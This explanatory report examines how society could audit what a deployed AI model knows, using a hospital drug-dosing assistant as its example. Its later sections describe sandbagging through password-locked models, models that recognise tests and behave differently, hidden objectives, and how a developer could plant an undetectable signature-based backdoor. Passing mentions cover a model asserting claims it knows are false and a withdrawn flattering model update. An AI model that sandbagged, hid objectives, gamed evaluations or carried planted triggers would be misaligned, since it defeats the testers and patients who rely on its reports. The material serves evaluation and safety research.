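# What a Deployed AI Knows, How It Learned, and Whether Its Knowledge Matches the World: Can Society Get Answers It Can Check?

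## The three questions and the terms they need

Most AI systems in wide use today are learners, meaning that their abilities come from training on data or experience rather than from hand-written rules. A company can deploy a learner, or put it to real use, without anyone having a list of what it has learned. People who rely on the system or live with its effects may therefore want answers to three questions: What does it know? How did it learn that? Does its knowledge still agree with the facts? The proposal that developers should have to answer these questions before deployment draws on research into testing, the internal workings of models and the origins of data, and on the older practice of auditing. It has no single founding text.

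### A dosing assistant in a hospital

Take an assistant that advises hospital staff on drug doses. Similar products are already in use. OpenAI (2026) launched ChatGPT for Healthcare in January 2026, with Boston Children's Hospital and Cedars-Sinai among the first customers. In September the company connected it to Epic, which many hospitals use for patient records, and to DailyMed, a public collection of US drug labels (OpenAI, *Healthcare organizations can now connect EHR and additional industry data to ChatGPT*, 2026).

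A doctor might ask such an assistant for a dose of cefepime, an antibiotic, for a woman of 25 whose kidneys have stopped making urine. Her body clears the drug slowly. Too much can harm the nervous system, and too little leaves the infection untreated. In *User Beware*, Hambrick, Dubinsky and colleagues (2026) gave this case to six assistants between July and September 2025, along with two harder ones about children on continuous dialysis. The assistants' agreement with doses the team had worked out from the medical literature averaged 63%, ranging from 28% for Google's Gemini to 94% for OpenEvidence, a product trained on medical texts. The team also asked the same assistant identical questions three times in fresh sessions, and in the worst instance the highest daily dose was about eleven times the lowest.

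Those were mostly free versions from mid-2025, tested on only three cases, so the percentages are a poor guide to current products. Even so, the variation between repeats matters. When the same question produces several doses, a description of what the assistant knows about cefepime has to include the range of its answers and how often it gives each one.

It is harder to find out how the assistant learned its doses. In *Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety*, Ong, Jin and colleagues (2025) had pharmacists in Singapore look for planted prescribing errors with and without an AI assistant. They found 61% of the errors with the assistant and 46% without it, though the differences between the working methods were not statistically significant. For wrong doses, their accuracy fell from 52% to 43% when they used the assistant. Ong and colleagues pointed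 to the model's training data, which was broad and not limited to curated drug information or the latest dosing guidelines. That may well be right, but the explanation remains a conjecture because the developer had not published the data.

The third question arises because medical advice changes. Capecitabine and fluorouracil are cancer drugs, and one enzyme breaks down more than 80% of the fluorouracil in the body. Some people inherit gene variants that leave them without the enzyme, and an ordinary dose can kill them. OncLive reported that an earlier fluorouracil label advised doctors only to consider a genetic test. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) then added its strongest type of warning to capecitabine in October 2025 and to fluorouracil in February 2026, according to the University of Michigan's *Expert Q&A*. Doctors should now test before treatment unless the patient needs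 the drug immediately, as the FDA's *Safety labeling update for capecitabine and fluorouracil (5-FU)* explains. A model whose training text ended in mid-2025 could have learned only the older advice, and the label changes did not update the model.

A live connection to DailyMed helps with this but may not be enough. When Ong and colleagues let their models retrieve reference documents, accuracy rose for every model except the best, which fell from 51% to 49%. One explanation they offered is that models sometimes rely on what they learned in training even when a retrieved document contradicts it.

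The facts in this example are part of shared reality, meaning the facts that independent parties can check by observation, experiment, records or proof. Anyone can read the label, and a second laboratory can repeat the genetic test.

### How developers make and release a model

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, describes how developers build a current AI model. They first collect and filter a very large body of text, images or other data. Then comes pre-training, in which a language model repeatedly predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Each time a prediction is wrong, an algorithm slightly adjusts the weights, the numbers that set the strength of the connections inside the network. The model goes through billions or trillions of examples, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised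 chips. The result is a base model, which can continue almost any kind of text. Given a bad medical text, it can continue in the same bad style.

Post-training turns the base model into something people can use. Developers train it further on selected examples, such as good answers to medical questions. They also use reinforcement learning, or training by reward, in which the model produces answers, a scoring method grades them, and the algorithm shifts the weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The scores may come from human preferences or, for mathematics and computer code, from an automatic check of the result. The source of the reward matters for the dosing assistant because a human rater without a pharmacist's training may prefer a fluent answer that gives the wrong dose.

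The developer then combines the model with other components, such as content filters, web search or a link to patient records, and releases the whole system. In ordinary use, a conversation changes the text the model is working from but not its weights, although some systems do keep learning after release. More often, the model changes when the developer releases a new version. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 and Fable 5.1 on September 1, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the next version on November 9. A careful answer about Fable 5.1 therefore described the newest version for less than ten weeks.

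A model's learning history is everything that shaped it: the data, the rewards, the order of training, the outputs of other models and any later updates. Outsiders usually see little of it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5.1, is more than 200 pages long but describes the training data in no more than a page. That description names only broad categories, such as publicly available web material, datasets that are not public, and text that other models produced, and gives a knowledge cutoff of June 2026. A later chapter reports on a review of the training process for cheating and similar behaviour. A hospital could not learn from the data description which dosing guidelines the training data included, or how often they appeared. Anthropic is not unusual in this. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that the public and policymakers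 know little about how most advanced models are developed, especially those that companies use only internally. It also accepts that trade secrets sometimes justify withholding details.

The developer cannot look up what a model knows, even with the full record and every weight in hand. A pharmacist can open the entry for cefepime in a hospital's drug database, read the dose and correct it, but a model has no such entry. Each training example slightly changed many weights, and each weight affects many outputs, so what the model learned about cefepime is spread through the network with no index. Marchal, Chan and colleagues at Google DeepMind and Google Research call this parametric knowledge, meaning information stored in the model's parameters, and note that people get it out by asking questions (*Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, 2026). The developer has to test and probe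 for it much as an outsider would, though with better access.

### What "knows" means

In this report, a model knows something if it can use the information to act or to answer, even if it never puts the information into words. An assistant that recommends lower doses as kidney function falls knows something about kidneys, even if it never states the rule. A false statement from a model also does not prove that it lacks the true information. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 follows instructions to assert claims it knows to be false more often than recent models do, when it judges the harm to be low.

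The definition makes no assumption about consciousness. It also sets aside the traditional philosophical account, on which knowledge requires at least a true belief held for good reason. Marchal and colleagues similarly argue that scholars dispute whether AI systems can have justified beliefs, but that these systems affect people whether or not the dispute is settled. The definition departs from ordinary English, in which nobody can know a falsehood. Under it, a model can "know" last year's drug label even if the label has since changed, so the third question has to be separate from the first.

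Some researchers want a stricter test. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, ask when a network contains a model of the world, and answer in terms of its internal workings. Let *w* be a state of the world, such as a patient's condition. An observation function α turns it into input, such as the notes in a chart, and the first part of the network, *f*₁, turns the input into an internal state. Let φ(*w*) be a simplified description of the world, such as the rate at which the patient's kidneys clear a drug. The network contains a world model if some simple function *g* can read that description off the internal state:

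φ(*w*) = *g*(*f*₁(α(*w*)))

The network *uses* the world model if its output can be computed from that description. Its world model counts as *learned* only if no equally simple function could read the description directly from the input. If the clearance rate is already in the chart, for example, finding it inside the network is not evidence that training produced it.

Li and colleagues point out that a program with a long enough lookup table could predict every position in tic-tac-toe without any model of the game. That program would know the game by the working definition but not by the stricter test. The working definition is the better starting point for a hospital, because a dose does the same good or harm however the program arrived at it. The stricter test becomes important when a patient is unlike anyone in the test cases, because a program that had only memorised answers would have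 none for that patient.

### What makes an answer auditable

An auditable answer has four parts: a claim about a model, evidence for the claim, someone independent of the developer who can check that evidence, and a consequence if the claim fails. For the hospital assistant, the claim might be that a named version, connected to DailyMed, recommends a cefepime dose within the reference range in at least 95% of adult cases of kidney failure. The evidence would be the cases, the full outputs, and the reference doses with their sources. The checker might be a hospital pharmacy that can rerun the test on the same version and add its own cases. If the result is below 95%, the hospital would switch off the dosing function.

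Michael Rowe's *Epistemic accountability*, a work on education, lists three similar features that let people hold a source to account: they can question it, they can trace its claims to evidence, and it faces consequences for being wrong. A textbook author with a record of errors loses readers and reputation. According to Rowe, a generative AI system faces no such consequences, which is a reason to write them into the definition rather than rely on the market to impose them.

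A model's account of its own reasoning does not meet this standard. Hambrick and colleagues asked each assistant to explain the dose it recommended. In one case, a ten-kilogram toddler on dialysis, Claude correctly worked out the flow through the dialysis machine and applied standard equations to a published model of the drug. It then recommended 320 to 400 milligrams a day, less than half of what the literature supports, without showing how the equations led there. A hurried reader could easily have missed the error because the pharmacology on the page looked sound. More generally, Marchal and colleagues warn that the reasoning current models write out can be a plausible explanation for an output that was already settled. They ask instead for claims that others could prove wrong, with a trail of evidence and a statement of the conditions under which the conclusion would no longer hold.

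A company's statement comes closer to an answer society can check, and is often true. OpenAI reported that physicians rated 99.1% of responses safe when ChatGPT worked with patient records, across 4,363 ratings and 27 clinical uses. The claim is specific, but the announcement does not include the cases, the responses, the definition of "safe", or any consequence if another group gets a lower figure. About 39 ratings fell outside the 99.1%, and a hospital pharmacist would want to know how many of those concerned a dose.

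### Sutton's verifier, and who runs it

The computer scientist Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, raised an early form of the third question in a short note. Sutton (2001) argued that an AI must be able to keep its own knowledge correct if people are not to do it themselves. This is hard because even a short claim can take a lot of work to verify. To verify "I can get to the lunchroom by going down one floor", a robot needs routines for finding the stairs, opening doors and coping with a closed stairway, and a separate test of whether it has reached the lunchroom. Sutton thought the robots of the day had the routines but lacked the test. A robot might recognise a doorway, fail to get through it, and go on recognising doorways in the same way. If a robot with a chair detector could also try to sit down and measure its success, it could correct the detector without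 asking anyone.

*Verification, The Key to AI*, a companion note dated the next day, turned this into the principle that an AI system can create and maintain knowledge only as far as it can verify that knowledge itself. The chess computer Deep Blue verified its choice of move by searching through the positions that could follow, but it could not verify the hand-tuned formula that scored those positions. Sutton concluded that knowledge people must maintain stays brittle and cannot grow beyond what they can monitor.

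Language models have since undercut Sutton's argument about size. They hold far more information than any team could monitor, and they learned most of it from human text without the kind of test Sutton had in mind. The complaint about reliability has held up better, and Sutton has not withdrawn it. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton rejected the view that imitating human text gives a model a sound starting point, and asked what the "actual knowledge" was supposed to be.

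For a drug dose, the equivalent of trying to sit down is a blood test that shows whether the drug has reached the right concentration. Of the responses that Hambrick and colleagues collected, 98% recommended such monitoring. But the hospital draws the blood, and the result does not change the weights of the model that suggested the dose. People therefore have to do the checking, which changes what checking requires.

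One change concerns language. Sutton wanted an AI to maintain its own representations, "perhaps different from those of others". A private category of sittable things works well for a robot, but outsiders can only check claims in terms they share, such as milligrams per day for a patient of a given weight. They also need a measurement that does not come from the system. If the robot's test of sitting were faulty, it would pass faulty chairs, and the robot could not detect the error.

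Checking also takes time and effort, as Sutton's lunchroom example suggests, and society would have to do it for many systems at once. The AI researcher Jason Wei notes in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* that anyone can propose a new diet in a sentence, but finding out whether it benefits the general population would take years. Wei adds that preparation can make checking easier, as an answer key does for a mathematics problem. Medicine has prepared more than most fields, with trials, drug labels and reference works, but its sources disagree. Claude's doses matched the literature review by Hambrick and colleagues 69% of the time and Lexicomp, a reference that many hospitals use, 28% of the time.

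## Why answers might be required before deployment, and why good test results might be enough

Even one drug dose takes work to check, and someone has to decide whether that work comes before release or after it. The argument for doing it before release has five premises:

1. A widely used model spreads its errors faster than people correct them.
2. Where a model outdoes experts, users cannot catch its mistakes from their own knowledge.
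3. Tests sample only a small part of what a model does.
4. Trust therefore needs evidence about what the model contains, how it learned it, and whether it agrees with the facts.
5. Developers hold that evidence and society does not.

The conclusion is that release should wait for the evidence. The premise about what trust requires is a judgement about how much evidence is enough. The other four premises are empirical, and some are better supported than others.

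### How well the premises hold up

Marchal and colleagues describe how errors could spread. An AI system preparing a report on market mood picks up an invented story about a company's collapse and reports it as news, and other systems repeat it. If most people also rely on models with overlapping training data, those models will tend to share blind spots. Marchal and colleagues are making a forecast and did not measure how fast errors spread or how fast people correct them. Central control can also speed up correction. *The Open-Box Fallacy*, an anonymous 2026 position paper that defends the rival view, mentions a GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 because it made the model too ready to flatter and agree. No publisher could recall a textbook that quickly, but the withdrawal could not undo what people had already done on the model's advice.

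A field experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, cited in *The Open-Box Fallacy*, gives more direct evidence that users miss mistakes. Consultants worked on a complex management task that was beyond the AI's ability, and those who used the AI were 19 percentage points less likely to reach a correct solution than those who worked without it. They missed the model's errors even though the model was worse at the task than they were. Marchal and colleagues expect the problem to grow because, once AI systems know more than people do, evaluators will be unable to judge the answers and will have to judge whether the reasoning is plausible, consistent and testable. Mathematics is a partial exception because a proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a formal proof, can confirm a result that none of its users could have found.

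*The Checking Problem* (2026) compared four models on the kind of work a regulated firm does. One, whose weights anyone can download, scored 0.927 overall but 0.319 on reconciliation, the task of saying whether a statement's figures agree and, if not, by how much they differ. The other three scored between 0.917 and 0.986 on that task. A firm that looked only at the overall score could have chosen a model that does one of its jobs badly. The result supports requiring answers before deployment, but it also supports relying on tests, because a test of the specific job exposed the weakness.

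The claim that developers hold the evidence is partly right. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists such information gaps among the main obstacles to managing risk. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) measured one of these gaps at nine companies that sell access to their models. Seven published quantitative safety results, but none gave outsiders a way to verify that the model they were using was the one evaluated. Six had terms of service that restrict benchmarking or that a company could interpret as restricting it. One person did the scoring, so some counts could be wrong, but the team searched for counterexamples wherever every company scored zero.

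Developers could disclose much of a model's learning history because they hold the training data and logs. But they have no list of what the model knows, so complying with a rule that required one would take new research as well as openness. The premise therefore goes too far in assuming that developers have all the evidence and merely withhold it.

Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, argue that good test results are not enough to support some safety claims. If training has given a model a hidden objective, a goal that does not show up in testing, its test record will look exactly like that of a model with no such goal, so passing more tests cannot establish that the goal is absent. For claims of this kind, they want evidence from inside the model. They consider tests sufficient for bias, robustness, and whether a model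 has a given ability. They also accept that interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, is not yet mature enough to fill the gap on its own, and they propose voluntary pilot schemes before any legal requirement.

Marchal and colleagues instead ask for agreed levels of competence in each field before widespread deployment, supported by records of where information came from. *Certified Safe* (2024) comes closest to the conclusion and proposes a scheme in which a regulator approves the most advanced models. None of these works proposes requiring all three answers for every model.

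Even if all five premises are true, the conclusion follows only if the evidence can be obtained in a reasonable time and waiting for it does less harm than the errors it prevents. People who think validated performance should decide the matter doubt both conditions.

### The case for validation

*The Open-Box Fallacy* accepts that looking inside a model can produce useful evidence. The fallacy of the title is to make that evidence the deciding condition for deployment. A hospital needs to know whether a particular use is safe and well supervised, and an explanation of the network's internals does not settle that. The paper therefore attaches permission to a use and sets six conditions. For the dosing assistant, they would work roughly like this:

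- The permission covers a stated task, such as antibiotic doses for adults.
- Someone can check the outputs independently.
- The hospital monitors for failures after release.
- A named party is responsible.
- Patients can obtain reasons and appeal.
- The hospital has decided in advance what would make it withdraw the assistant.

An assessor gives a deployment *d* a score *v*ᵢ(*d*) of 1 for each condition it meets and 0 for each it does not. The overall result is the lowest of the six:

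VC_min(*d*) = min(*v*₁(*d*), …, *v*₆(*d*))

One missing condition blocks deployment, however good the test scores are. The paper cites a review of 692 FDA-approved AI medical devices. Only 62 of them (9.0%) had documents that included a forward-looking study of performance after release. If the documents are a fair guide, the monitoring condition alone would have stopped most of those devices.

The paper's main evidence against relying on internals is a clinical study by Basu and colleagues (2026). Information about hazards was present in a model's internal representations 53 percentage points more often than the model acted on it in its output. The paper concludes that understanding a model does not give control over it. That is a good reason to doubt that interpretability can repair a model, but a weaker reason to ignore interpretability when deciding whether to release one, since a hospital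 that can detect a fault can decline to use the product without knowing how to fix it.

Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel (2025), in *Beyond Explainability*, reach a similar position from law. They sort what they call Artificial Knowledge systems by whether their outputs are reliable and whether people can explain them. They consider that a reliable but opaque system can be acceptable with testing before and after release, outside auditors, and strict liability, which makes a developer pay for harm even if nobody proves carelessness. They worry more about a system that gives good explanations for wrong answers, because the explanations can lead people to trust bad advice. They draw on existing studies and legal texts and report no new tests.

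Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel also warn that validation must not become an excuse for opacity, and they want developers to document their data sources, so this side also asks for part of the learning history. Both sides want independent checks before release. They disagree about whether developers must also account for what a model contains and how it learned it when the system has passed its tests, has a narrow use, and will be continually monitored.

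### Medicines and surgeons

Supporters of validation often point to medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin as a painkiller for nearly a century before anyone understood how it worked, and they still do not know exactly why lithium stabilises mood. *Data over dialogue* (2025), which reviews the argument, also lists penicillin, acetaminophen and a common class of antidepressants. The FDA does not require a company to know a drug's mechanism if the drug is safe and shows some benefit, according to *Computational analyses of mechanism of action (MoA)*, which gives the diabetes drug metformin as an example. Relying on theory can even harm patients, as when surgeons long performed radical mastectomies because they believed that removing more tissue would keep breast cancer from returning, until clinical trials refuted the idea.

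Unexplained drugs are now the exception, though. Of the 583 new drugs the FDA approved between 2013 and 2023, *Comparison of drug approvals of the FDA and EMA* classed the mechanism of 49, about 8%, as unclear. Besides reviewing trial results, the FDA can inspect a drug company's data, processes and systems at will, as *Certified Safe* notes. Outsiders have no comparable view of how a developer trained a model. The precedent from medicine therefore supports both releasing a product that nobody fully understands and letting an inspector see how the company made it.

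*The promise and perils of AI in medicine* (2025) raises a different objection, that medicine is also a relationship between people. It grants that opacity may not matter if health outcomes are all that count, but a patient may want to know why a doctor chose a treatment. A doctor who cannot explain aspirin's chemistry can still say why a particular patient should take it, but may be unable to say why that patient should follow an opaque system's recommendation.

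The comparison with human experts has a similar weakness. *The Open-Box Fallacy* proposes to treat AI the way licensing boards treat surgeons. A board relies on training, examinations, supervised practice, monitoring of results, and the power to take the licence away, rather than on examining the surgeon's nerve cells. But the board also knows where the surgeon trained and under whom, which is a kind of learning history.

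A board can also infer more from a person's exam results than from a model's. Anyone who can pass an advanced surgical exam can surely count the letters in a word. The paper itself cites Fu and colleagues (2024), who found that language models recognise letters but fail to count them reliably. When abilities are this uneven, success on a hard question is poor evidence of success on an easier one. The paper proposes licensing one narrow use at a time, which does reduce this problem. Narrow licensing does not address scale, however, because a fault in a model is present in every hospital that uses it, whereas a surgeon's bad habit harms that surgeon's own patients.

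### What makes a drug trial informative

A trial predicts how a drug will perform because certain conditions hold, and a general-purpose model meets few of them.

First, *Advancing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare Through Meta-Research* (2026), a report on a workshop whose participants often compared AI to drugs, warns that a drug has a stable composition while an AI system changes through updates, retraining and shifts in its surroundings. For example, Abraham and Bucknall report that the Chinese company DeepSeek offered a model called deepseek-chat for nineteen months and changed the model behind that name across ten documented releases. A company can also alter the filters or hidden instructions around a model without changing its weights. Companies choose whether to make such changes under the same name. Replicate, a company that hosts other developers' models, labels each version with a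 code computed from its contents, so a tester can later confirm that nothing has changed. Other companies could do the same or something close to it.

A trial also recruits patients from the group the drug is meant for, so its results are evidence about later patients of the same kind. Nobody can define an equivalent group of questions for a model that people ask about everything. *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (2025) argues that this generality makes generative AI a poor target for regulation, and also notes that effective evaluations are hard to design. Licensing one use at a time restores a definite group, and *The Open-Box Fallacy* proposes measuring what share of real questions falls inside it. That can work for a product that only answers dosing questions, but it does little about a doctor who types the same question into a free chatbot.

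Researchers in a trial agree in advance on what to measure, such as survival or blood pressure. But much of what a clinical model produces is prose, and there is no single correct paragraph to compare it with. Developers increasingly use a second model to judge it. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) reports that when one such judge replaced an expert panel, the preferred text changed in 41.7% of paired comparisons. A trial's result could therefore depend on whether experts or a model judged the text, though the figure does not show that the panel was right.

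Finally, a model may behave differently in a test than in real use, whereas a tablet behaves the same way in a trial as in a patient's home. *The Open-Box Fallacy* cites work by Needham and colleagues (2025), who gave models transcripts of tests and of real use. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, now several generations old, would rank a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one about 83% of the time, against 92% for people. That result covers only recognition, but AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* describes models that can also change their behaviour when they recognise a test. Better record-keeping would not solve this. Of the differences between models and drugs, this one most weakens the case that tests are enough, because a model might do well only because it recognised the test. The problem is greatest for hidden objectives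 and much smaller for an ordinary dosing error, which a model has no evident reason to conceal.

### Liability and resilience

Society could also let companies release models and deal with the harm afterwards. Under liability, a developer or hospital pays when its system injures someone, which gives it a reason to test well without a regulator having to specify the tests. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor agree with earlier work by Marchant and Stevens that risks are hard to establish before a technology is in use, and that liability suits AI better than advance analysis does (*AI as Normal Technology*, Knight First Amendment Institute). But the cause of an injury can be uncertain, and the threat of lawsuits can discourage useful products.

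Uncertainty about causes is the more serious limit here. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast transport accidents, where investigators can usually trace the harm to a product, with social media, where researchers still dispute the effects. A tenfold overdose is like a transport accident, while a small bias in a model's advice to millions of people is more like social media. Even in the overdose case, investigators need a record of which version of the assistant gave the advice. Liability therefore depends on some of the same evidence that people who argue for waiting want before deployment, although courts need it later and for fewer systems.

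Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, the capacity of society to absorb a shock and keep working. They would put the main defences close to where harm happens. A model asked to write a persuasive email has no information about whether the email is for marketing or for fraud, so filters in the email system protect people better than limits on the model. That example is mainly about misuse, but in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* they extend the approach to more diffuse risks and warn against "the false comfort of prediction".

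The downstream defences against a wrong dose are the pharmacist and the blood test. The blood test is independent of the model, but the pharmacist may not be. In the study by Ong and colleagues, pharmacists were less accurate on wrong doses when they used the AI assistant. That was one study of one kind of error, but resilience depends on avoiding this effect, where a defence gets weaker because it relies on the system it is supposed to check.

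Narayanan and Kapoor also expected organisations to demand good performance on minor tasks before trusting AI with important ones. When they wrote, they saw no rapid adoption in high-stakes work. Since then, hospitals have begun connecting ChatGPT to patient records.

### What waiting costs

If a model gives better advice than patients would otherwise get, every week of delay harms someone. Those patients are hard to identify, whereas the victim of a bad dose has a name, so regulators may pay too little attention to them. A simple calculation shows what the trade-off depends on. Let *p* be the chance that a model has a serious flaw which a check would find, *h* the harm the flaw would do each week, and *T* the number of weeks before anyone noticed it in use. Let *b* be the weekly benefit of a sound model and *t* the length of the delay in weeks. Waiting is then worthwhile if

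*p* × *h* × *T* > (1 − *p*) × *b* × *t*

Suppose there is a one in ten chance of a flaw, and a flawed model does as much harm each week as a sound one does good. A six-week delay would be worthwhile only if the flaw would otherwise go unnoticed for more than 54 weeks. If the harm were ten times as great, that threshold would fall to a little over five weeks. Errors that spread quickly increase *h*, and errors that users cannot catch increase *T*, so the argument for waiting begins with those two premises. A check that finds few flaws lowers *p*, so the delay achieves little.

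Narayanan and Kapoor object to calculations like this for catastrophic risks, because there are no similar past events to estimate the probabilities from and forecasters' guesses can differ by orders of magnitude. The objection is weaker for the dosing assistant, because a hospital has its own records of prescribing errors and can run a trial.

The length of the delay also depends on how the regulator organises the work. Drug trials take years partly because the results of each phase shape the next, and because the FDA may take up to 30 days to review each one. *Certified Safe* points out that training an advanced model usually takes several months, and proposes that the developer and regulator use that time to prepare. A review as long as a drug trial would make little sense for a product like Claude Fable 5.1, which its developer soon replaced. A single check before release would also miss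 anything a model learned afterwards.

Restrictions can do harm that nobody foresees. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), Narayanan and Kapoor recall that the US government once limited exports of encryption software for fear of helping criminals. Courts and later administrations lifted the limits, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. They also say that freely downloadable models are at most a few months behind the best ones, so holding back a leading model gains little time. Yet they consider testing before release a fairly mild measure that could be useful because it can give defenders time to prepare. If a model is good at finding software flaws, even a short delay could help.

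### What each side would have to show

Those who would require answers before deployment need to show that evidence about a model's contents and history predicts failures that good tests miss. A hospital group could test this with two dosing assistants that score equally well on the same validated test. Auditors with access to the training records and weights would predict which assistant will do worse on patients unlike those in the test, and pharmacists would then measure the results. If the auditors did no better than chance, there would be little reason to delay this kind of product to gather such evidence.

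Supporters of validation need to show that test results for a fixed version and a stated use still hold after release. This requires follow-up studies, which most approved medical devices in the 2024 review lacked. Supporters also need to address the possibility that a model has hidden objectives. *The Open-Box Fallacy* concedes that internal evidence is necessary wherever it is the only reliable signal. The two sides therefore agree more than their papers' titles suggest about models that could conceal a dangerous goal. It is still unclear whether interpretability can supply that evidence.

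Resilience depends on downstream checks that keep working as models improve and people come to rely on those models. Someone also has to pay for the checks, and Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that the US government has so far done little. Liability depends on whether an injured patient's lawyer can find out which version of a model gave the advice and what the developer knew about that version at the time.

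## Finding out what a model knows

A developer can disclose only what it has found out about its model, and it learns most of that by asking the model questions. This method works on any model and resembles how people will use the product. But it has some limits that asking more questions can't remove, so researchers have also begun to read models' internal states.

### Getting a model to show what it knows

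Elicitation means trying to get a model to show all it knows and can do. The simplest way is to change the prompt, for example by rewording the question, adding worked examples or asking for step-by-step reasoning. A tester can also give the model tools, such as a calculator or a drug reference, or train it further on a few examples of the task.

A low score may mean that the model lacks the knowledge or that the tester failed to bring it out. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained models on the life stories of 100 invented people. The models got more than 80% right on open questions, such as what someone's favourite food was, but did little better than guessing on yes-or-no questions about the same facts. A tester who had used only yes-or-no questions would have concluded that the training had taught the models almost nothing.

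The scoring method can hide knowledge too. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that often answered "No" whatever the right answer was. On one set of questions its accuracy was 50%, no better than chance. Yet when a random question whose correct answer was "Yes" was compared with a random one whose correct answer was "No", the model gave "Yes" a higher probability on the "Yes" question about 83% of the time.

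A model may also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation with Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt and colleagues (2024) trained models to do badly at a task unless the prompt contained a password. A little more training on good answers often restored the full ability without the password. Prompting alone is less dependable. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) cites a contest in which auditors who could only exchange text with the models could not pick out the sandbagging ones.

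Further training may teach the model the ability that the tester wanted to measure. The number of examples helps the tester judge whether it did. Ten worked cases could get a model to use what it already knows about kidney function, but they could hardly teach it pharmacology.

One good demonstration is enough to show that a model can do something, but a failed test shows only that the model didn't do it under the methods the testers tried. A report of a low score should therefore describe those methods. This matters most when a developer wants the model to lack certain knowledge, for instance after filtering dangerous material out of the training data.

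### What a clean test record proves

Suppose a hospital tests its dosing assistant on *n* independent cases and finds no dangerous dose. If the true chance of a dangerous dose in each case is *p*, the chance of seeing none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This equals 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. So if *n* independent trials produce no failures, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

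With 3,000 clean trials, the bound is one in 1,000. That result is compatible with a true rate of zero, but also with 1,000 dangerous doses in a million uses. To lower the bound to one in a million, the hospital would need three million clean trials. A pharmacist who took five minutes to check each one would need 250,000 hours, or about 125 working years.

The rule also assumes that the trials resemble real use. If the hospital wrote 3,000 variations on the same 20 patients, it would have closer to 20 independent trials. Even a representative sample can miss failures in rare patients. If one patient in 1,000 has an unusual combination of conditions, a sample of 3,000 contains about three of them, and the failure rate in that group could be above 60% even if the model fails on none of the three.

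If a model can recognise tests, the assumption fails, and better sampling may not fix the problem. Suppose a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, and it recognises nine tests in ten. Only the 300 trials it does not recognise, out of 3,000, are evidence about real use, so the bound rises from 0.1% to 1%. If it recognises every test, the clean record is no evidence of how it behaves with patients. The tester usually does not know which case applies. The rule of three is still useful for ordinary dosing errors, but much weaker for behaviour that a model has been trained to conceal.

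### Backdoors that questions cannot find

More testing helps find failures scattered among ordinary cases, but a dishonest developer can put failures where no tester will look. A backdoor is a hidden mechanism that changes a model's output when the input carries a secret signal. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that hires an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The model does well on the bank's test data. The company then sells applicants a secret way to change a few digits of the requested amount so that the model approves the loan.

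Their definition starts from an honest training procedure that produces a classifier *h*, which answers +1 or −1. The dishonest procedure produces a classifier *h̃* together with a secret key. Anyone with the key can take any input *x* and make a slightly different input *x*′ for which the answer flips:

*h̃*(*x*′) = −*h̃*(*x*)

The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm without the key can tell *h̃* from *h*. "Efficient" here means the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

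Goldwasser and her co-authors prove two main results. One is that every training procedure has a backdoored counterpart that testers cannot detect if they can only send inputs and read outputs. The proof assumes, as most of modern cryptography does, that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse.

The construction uses digital signatures. A secret key lets its owner sign a message, a public key lets anyone check the signature, and nobody without the secret key can feasibly forge one. The dishonest company adds a signature check to the honest classifier. The check treats most of the loan application as the message and a few unimportant digits as the signature. It flips the classifier's answer only when the signature is valid, and on nearly every application it is invalid. To find even one input on which the classifiers with and without the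 check differ, a tester would have to forge a signature.

Queries alone therefore cannot guarantee that a model has no hidden trigger. The honest and backdoored models would give the same answers to any set of questions a tester could feasibly devise, so the tester would have to certify both or neither. The theorem does not rule out measuring the ordinary error rate, which is practically the same for both models.

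The other result holds even when the tester has everything, including the weights and the training data, but it applies to far fewer models. It covers Random Fourier Features, a method for training a small network whose first layer is random. If certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard to solve, a company could run this method faithfully on the bank's own data, tamper only with the random numbers, and still plant a backdoor that no efficient inspection would find. Goldwasser's team also proves a similar result for another small network with one hidden layer, under a different assumption.

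The second result concerns networks with one hidden layer, which are far simpler than large language models, so it does not show that inspecting a large language model's weights is futile. The signature construction does not hide the signature check from someone who reads the code. Both results concern deliberate sabotage rather than accidental faults. One remedy that Goldwasser and colleagues discuss is for the company to prove that it ran the agreed training procedure with properly generated random numbers, but this would take much more computing than the training itself. Another is to add random noise to each input, which works only if the noise is larger than the change that triggers the backdoor.

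Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers an attacker with less power than the dishonest company, who can plant a trigger only through the labels on training examples. If a training procedure can learn the secret rule from *m* labelled examples, then a defender with *m* such examples can run the same procedure and recover the rule. The attacker therefore cannot install a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn. In experiments on four language models, the attack and the defence both succeeded when the rule was easy to learn and both stayed at chance when it was hard. The defender still has to obtain examples of triggered inputs, which may be difficult before an attack has happened.

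### Reading the internal state

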